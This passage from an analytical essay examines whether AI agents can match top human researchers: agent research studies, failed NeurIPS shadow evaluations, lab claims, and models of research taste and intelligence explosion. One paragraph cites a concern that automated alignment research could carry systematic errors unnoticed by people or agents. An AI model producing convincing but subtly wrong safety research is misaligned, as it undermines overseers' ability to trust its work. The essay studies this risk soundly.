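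But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, which put them at a severe disadvantage under this scoring. Chen and colleagues measured each behaviour with three to five tests and multiplied the results, as in Shockley's model of hurdles, so a method that fixed 80% of the problem on two tests and nothing on the third scored zero. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Researchers who had seen their results could have worked on the tests their methods failed, as the agents did.

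The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than it really was. But the winning methods helped on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so luck can't explain all of their success. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the study as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A fair contest would give the human researchers the same 48 hours and access to scores as the agents.

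In both studies, the agents could use a trusted score to find out when they were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, where research is hard to check, an automated programme could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. More success on scored problems would not remove this concern.

### Two unpublished questions

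*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test agents on questions without a score, called a shadow evaluation. An agent is given the central question from a paper that is not yet public, and researchers who worked on that paper review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

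They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra money for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

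Kirgis and colleagues traced this to five failings. The first was poor judgement about what counts as good research. The agents tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could be useful, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

They also lacked creativity after their first ideas failed. Each agent could get reviews from other AI systems, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or looked at the question differently.

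A related weakness was that the agents didn't go back far enough. The agent working on tables of data considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of resuming its search for a working detector, it wrote a paper arguing that one wasn't possible. So the agents were poor at judging when to stop, dropping ideas too soon and continuing with papers they should have abandoned.

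The agents also managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Their last failing was drifting from their instructions. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

The result doesn't seem specific to one model or set of tools. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same problems, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. It also found a real dataset to test its ideas on, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial ones.

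Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But these two papers were not borderline cases, and their specific faults are easy to recognise. The agents also had far less time than the original researchers, who took months. More time alone probably would not have helped, though, because both agents left money unspent and one stopped seven hours before its deadline.

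The human standard here is a serious conference submission by specialists, well below the level of a Nobel laureate. Like the machine in the earlier table, the agents had one very weak factor. They were fast, knowledgeable and technically skilled, but this helped little without the judgement to see that the evidence was too weak. On the scored problems, the score partly made up for this lack of judgement.

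### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report faster progress, but outsiders can't check their evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention. That month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

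The figures are compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, since an intern with well-defined tasks doesn't have to decide what would make a good paper. They also don't measure how important the work was. If Claude led 26 projects out of 100, the figure would be the same whether all 26 were routine improvements or they included the year's best idea. The AI is being compared with the companies' own staff, who are probably well above average for the field, but neither figure shows how good its work was compared with theirs.

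### What Nobel laureates expect

*Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) reports the views of five Nobel laureates. Their opinions are interesting because they have done the kind of work in question, although they have no special knowledge of how AI will develop. Michael Levitt, who won the chemistry prize in 2013, says AI has quickly gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague. Craig Mello, a 2006 laureate in medicine, thinks AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people, especially if it controlled a robot.

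Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, uses AI heavily. His team described its work on crystals to ChatGPT in a page and a half. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to the team, and three rounds of experiments produced a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. He still doesn't expect AI to contribute more than people to prizewinning research in his lifetime, because he thinks that people cope better with chaos and that asking the right questions will become harder than answering them. His own example partly counts against this view, since the useful suggestions came from ChatGPT, although his team chose the problem, recognised which suggestions were worth trying and did the experiments.

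Stefan Hell, a 2014 Nobel laureate in chemistry, also stresses the need to recognize an important discovery. He says people have come very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without realizing it, and compares them to the Vikings, who reached America without changing the world. The two rejected papers give his view some support, because the agents misjudged the value of their own results.

Walter Gilbert, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980, is the most sceptical. He points out that models learn from papers that contain errors and fabrications, and that big discoveries come from results nobody expected. Students learn from the same flawed papers, but his point about unexpected results is harder to assess. KEKADA could follow up surprising results, but an agent in a real laboratory would first have to decide which surprises were mistakes, and Lean can't check that decision.

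## What machines equal to the best researchers would add

The agents in the two rejected NeurIPS projects did the engineering well but showed poor judgement about what was worth doing. If a company built an agent with the judgement of a median researcher, it could run a thousand of them, because software is easy to copy. But AI research also depends on computing power, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. The company can't copy its chips, so they would limit how many methods the agents could test.

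A company might have enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year. If it learns something important from one in ten of the experiments a median researcher chooses, it learns ten important things a year. A thousand copies of that researcher could prepare the experiments more carefully, but they could still run only 100. With a researcher whose choices were successful 3.7 times as often, the company would learn 37 important things a year.

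In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five AI researchers to imagine an extreme version of this. Everyone at their company would have 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give the company 900 times as much thinking. Its computing power would keep growing at the usual rate.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect automated researchers to outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude. They see the limit on experiments as one of two main obstacles to runaway progress, but think better experiments could partly overcome it. Abundant AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the important results are in, and learn more from each result. They could also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as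 OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Extra researchers help with some of this, but choosing informative small experiments takes taste.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If a project takes six months of thinking and coding and six months of waiting for training runs, a machine that did the thinking and coding instantly would only halve the total time. If the project is hopeless, a machine that could predict this before work started would save the whole year.

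It is only possible to choose well which ideas to test if their results are related. Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if the value of every idea were an independent random draw, AI wouldn't help at all, because the only way to find a good idea would be to test it. If similar ideas tend to give similar results, past experiments contain clues about the next one, and AI could help a great deal.

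### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed attempt to put numbers on this. It forecasts how quickly AI systems could take over AI research, and treats coding and research taste separately. Better coding makes a company faster at carrying out experiments, while better taste means that it learns more from each one. In simplified form,

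research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Coding labour and computing power both raise throughput, with diminishing returns. The developers are very unsure how much coding labour alone could speed up research. Their 90% range for the pace with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times normal. If the true figure is near the low end, adding coders would soon help very little, and taste would matter far more.

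The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each SD then multiplies taste by about 1.55:

taste = 3.7^(z/3)

where z is the number of SDs above the median. At six SDs, taste is about 14 times the median, and at nine SDs it is 3.7³, or about 50 times. Nine SDs corresponds roughly to one of the milestones in the model. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the company's best human is twice that person's lead over the median. If the best human is three SDs above the median, this machine is nine SDs above.

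In the model, machines replace every researcher they are better than, and the company's taste is the average across the machines and the remaining researchers. Under the model's assumed spread of taste, the researchers' average starts at 1.10 times the median. Machines with median taste would replace the weaker half and raise the average to 1.24, a gain of about an eighth. Machines at the 99.9th percentile would raise it to about 3.7, more than three times the original level. On these assumptions, most of the benefit from automating taste comes after machines pass the median researcher.

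One reviewer objected to the model's use of average taste, because the best people in a laboratory also set directions for everyone else. An earlier survey of researchers at AI companies supports the objection. It implied that a laboratory of only top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one of only median researchers, but only 2.5 times as fast as a real laboratory. A real laboratory would therefore be 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one, although its average taste in the model is only 10% higher. The respondents were guessing about overall progress, which depends on more than taste. But if their guesses are roughly right, laboratories already get much of the benefit of their best people's taste, and a machine that matched those people would add less than the model implies.

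The evidence that every SD multiplies taste by the same amount comes from a survey of 12 people. If the rule is right, taste should grow at the same rate per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The developers calculated both rates from the answers, and their ratio was 1.01 if the top meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100. The answers fit the rule within the human range, but they are opinions, not measurements of taste, and the developers advise treating them very skeptically.

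Nobody knows whether the rule holds beyond the human range. The same reviewer had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied that the rule is a good approximation around the human range, and that their model limits taste so that it grows more slowly than the exponential rule predicts.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that if ability in a profession of two million people follows a bell curve, the best person is about five SDs above the median. Finding someone at six SDs would take 500 Earths, and at seven SDs 400,000 Earths. By the same calculation, nine SDs would take more than four trillion, so data about people can't show what a researcher at that level would achieve.

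The stakes are high because better taste could help produce still better taste. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double their own taste, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The next two doublings take 9 months and just under 7, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling takes longer than the last, progress slows. With one developer's settings, there was a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last.

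### Converting ability into extra workers

Researchers at Forethought have estimated the value of better researchers in another way, by asking how many additional researchers of the same ability as before would speed up progress as much as a small increase in everyone's ability. In their example, either raising ability by one standard deviation or tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. They assume that each further standard deviation has the same effect.

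| Increase in ability | Equivalent number of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 SD | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 SDs | 27 times | 3.4 times |
| 9 SDs | 19,683 times | 38 times |

The last row can't be literally true, because 20,000 people would get in each other's way, and perhaps no number of average physicists would have found general relativity by 1915. Forethought acknowledges that the method makes two unrealistic assumptions, that ability converts into workers and that extra workers keep helping without limit. It hopes these roughly cancel out. The method requires the first SD to make progress 1.5 times as fast and every later SD to do the same, so it relies on much the same extrapolation as the AI Futures model.

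Small differences in the starting estimates also compound quickly. Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute, the computing power that would have produced the same improvement without better methods. Forethought's model implied that AI systems with ten times the effective compute would make research progress four times as fast. A recalculation, based partly on the survey of researchers at AI companies, gave only 2.2 times. Redwood Research speculates that effective compute might go through six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. If each increase had the same effect, research progress would become about 4,100 times as fast under the first estimate and about 113 times as fast under the second.

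### Why enormous pay doesn't show enormous ability

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that AI companies pay the top few researchers over $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn and over a hundred times what a typical postdoc earns. If pay reflected ability, one of these researchers would be worth over a hundred typical postdocs, and a machine that matched the best researchers would be worth far more than one that matched the average.

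But large differences in pay can come from small differences in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that several slightly worse people can't easily replace the best one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but he is far better known than the runner who came second.

AI researchers meet both conditions. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, and one researcher's choices would add half a per cent more to that than the next-best candidate's would. The company could pay the better researcher up to $100 million a year more without losing money, even if the two are almost equally good. Epoch AI adds that companies may also be paying for trade secrets, skill in managing teams, or an edge in a race with rivals.

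The second condition depends on computing power being scarce. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, while a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

The word "same" matters here because two very good researchers would do better if their chances of learning something were independent. If each had a 20% chance with each experiment, at least one would learn something 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). They would average 3.6 insights from the ten experiments and beat the superstar. People with different training may come close to this independence, but copies of one AI model probably wouldn't, since even different models often propose the same experiments. A thousand copies of a very good machine might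 therefore be much less useful than a thousand very good people.

The example also suggests that a machine equal to the best would add something, but perhaps not much. Three insights instead of two is a gain of 50%, far less than the difference in pay. The AI Futures figure of 3.7 is also compatible with a hundredfold difference in pay. As Epoch AI points out, simulating a top researcher would speed up progress much less if the superstar effect explains most of the gap in pay.

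### Ideas as apples

The calculations so far treat a better researcher as one who makes faster progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that machines and people may differ instead in which ideas they can find at all. They compare ideas for improving an algorithm to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but only reaches part of the way up, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple. The share of apples left is

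λ e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) e^(−h)

where λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, h is human effort and a is agent effort, each multiplied by how fast that picker finds apples. Both efforts reduce the number of low apples, but only human effort reduces the number of high ones.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and an agent can reach only the lowest 60. Each week, for the same cost, a person picks 20% of all the remaining apples, while the agent picks 70% of those remaining within its reach. The table shows how many apples are left, including for an imaginary agent that is as fast as the first but can reach the whole tree.

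| Time and workers | People | Agents that reach 60 apples | Agents that reach all 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 week, one worker | 80 | 58 | 30 |
| 3 weeks, one worker | 51 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 weeks, one worker | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 weeks, two workers | 11 | 40 | 0 |

The limited agent starts well but falls behind the person in the fifth week. Adding a second limited agent achieves almost nothing, while a second person picks another 22 apples. With these numbers, a company should pay for an agent for about a week and a half, then switch to people. An agent that could reach the whole tree would leave people little to do. In this model, the most important advantage of machines equal to the best researchers is that they can find ideas weaker machines never find, however many copies the company runs.

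Cunningham and Shetty take much of their evidence from AI research itself. In a public competition to train a copy of the language model GPT-2 as fast as possible, people and a few AI systems cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the improvements AI systems helped find cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard tricks such as replacing slow code with a faster library. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program in two days. About 20 helped, together giving an improvement of roughly 11%. Karpathy said he hadn't found these changes himself but that they weren't groundbreaking research.

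Cunningham and Shetty give only a rough estimate of how much agents could do in March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Agents have improved since then. The mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in a mountain range, reaching the tops of the lowest walls and then getting stuck until a better model arrives. The solutions to Erdős problems later in 2026 fit this comparison, since a stronger model solved problems that earlier ones had failed on.

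But "low" in this model means within an agent's reach. If an agent proves a famous theorem, the theorem must have been a low apple for that agent, however difficult people found it. This makes the model hard to test until someone can say in advance which ideas agents will miss. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that pickers search at random, and they are unsure how much their conclusions would change for a researcher with excellent taste, who searches selectively.

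### How wide is the human range?

If machines passed quickly from the level of a median researcher to that of the best, companies would have large numbers of median-level machines only briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects something like this. He argues that Einstein and a dull person seem far apart in intelligence because people mostly compare humans with one another. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two are almost at the same point, so an AI that reached ordinary human intelligence would probably pass Einstein soon after.

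AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, looked at how long machines took to get from a beginner's level to a champion's in various tasks. Chess and Go took decades. Chess programs played roughly like beginners in the late 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, about 40 years later, in 1997. If machines' research taste improved this slowly, they could take a long time to get from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's.

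Other abilities have improved much faster. Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation of human performance, in both competitive programming and a mathematics contest. OpenAI announced all three in the last four months of 2024. But a computer can check the answers to these tasks, which makes these abilities easier to train than taste.

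Yudkowsky compares the designs of minds, while AI Impacts' game histories measure calendar time, which depends on how fast computers and programs were improving. A small difference between two brains could produce a large difference in performance, and machines could cross that large difference quickly if progress were fast enough. The histories are better evidence for forecasting because they involve machines, but a chess program from the 1970s may be a poor guide to a language model.

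*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that machines could go far beyond the best people, based on how little human brains differ. It guesses that the very best researchers have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and years of experience are nearly the same. If such small differences matter so much, and the human range shows no sign of an upper limit, much better researchers should be possible. Eth and Davidson also doubt that progress would stop just above the human range, because that range is so wide.

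The tenfold figure is much higher than the AI Futures model implies. In that model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has about twice the taste of one at the 90th, and the best in a million has about 4.5 times as much. Part of what looks like taste may also be luck, reputation or good colleagues, which all contribute to the very unequal output of researchers. Small differences can also have large effects without leaving much room for improvement. For example, a student who gets the last step of a proof right may score twice as much as one who gets it wrong, but nobody can do better than a correct proof.

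Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if the best human researchers were close to the limit of what is possible. People learn taste from the few projects they have time to finish. A reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than anyone could study in a career. The prediction system that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs of methods is a small step in this direction. But Redwood Research warns that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range, even if they show no sign of it within that range. Experiments would also still take time to run, even if a system could judge them perfectly.

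### What forecasters expect

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events in general) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027.

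METR defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.

The experts' median barely moved. Some may already have expected AI to manage month-long projects, while others may have thought scarce computing power would hold back progress anyway. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on METR's existing day-long research tasks. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

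With so few participants, one or two people could shift a median considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive and says the experts weren't representative of AI researchers generally. The question also covered growth in computing power, so it didn't isolate the effect of better researchers. Still, both groups put the chance of such rapid progress at about one in five even if AI beat people at month-long projects. That is far below what a simple calculation with thousands of copied researchers would suggest.

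In another survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI was already changing the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR expects speed to rise more than value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.
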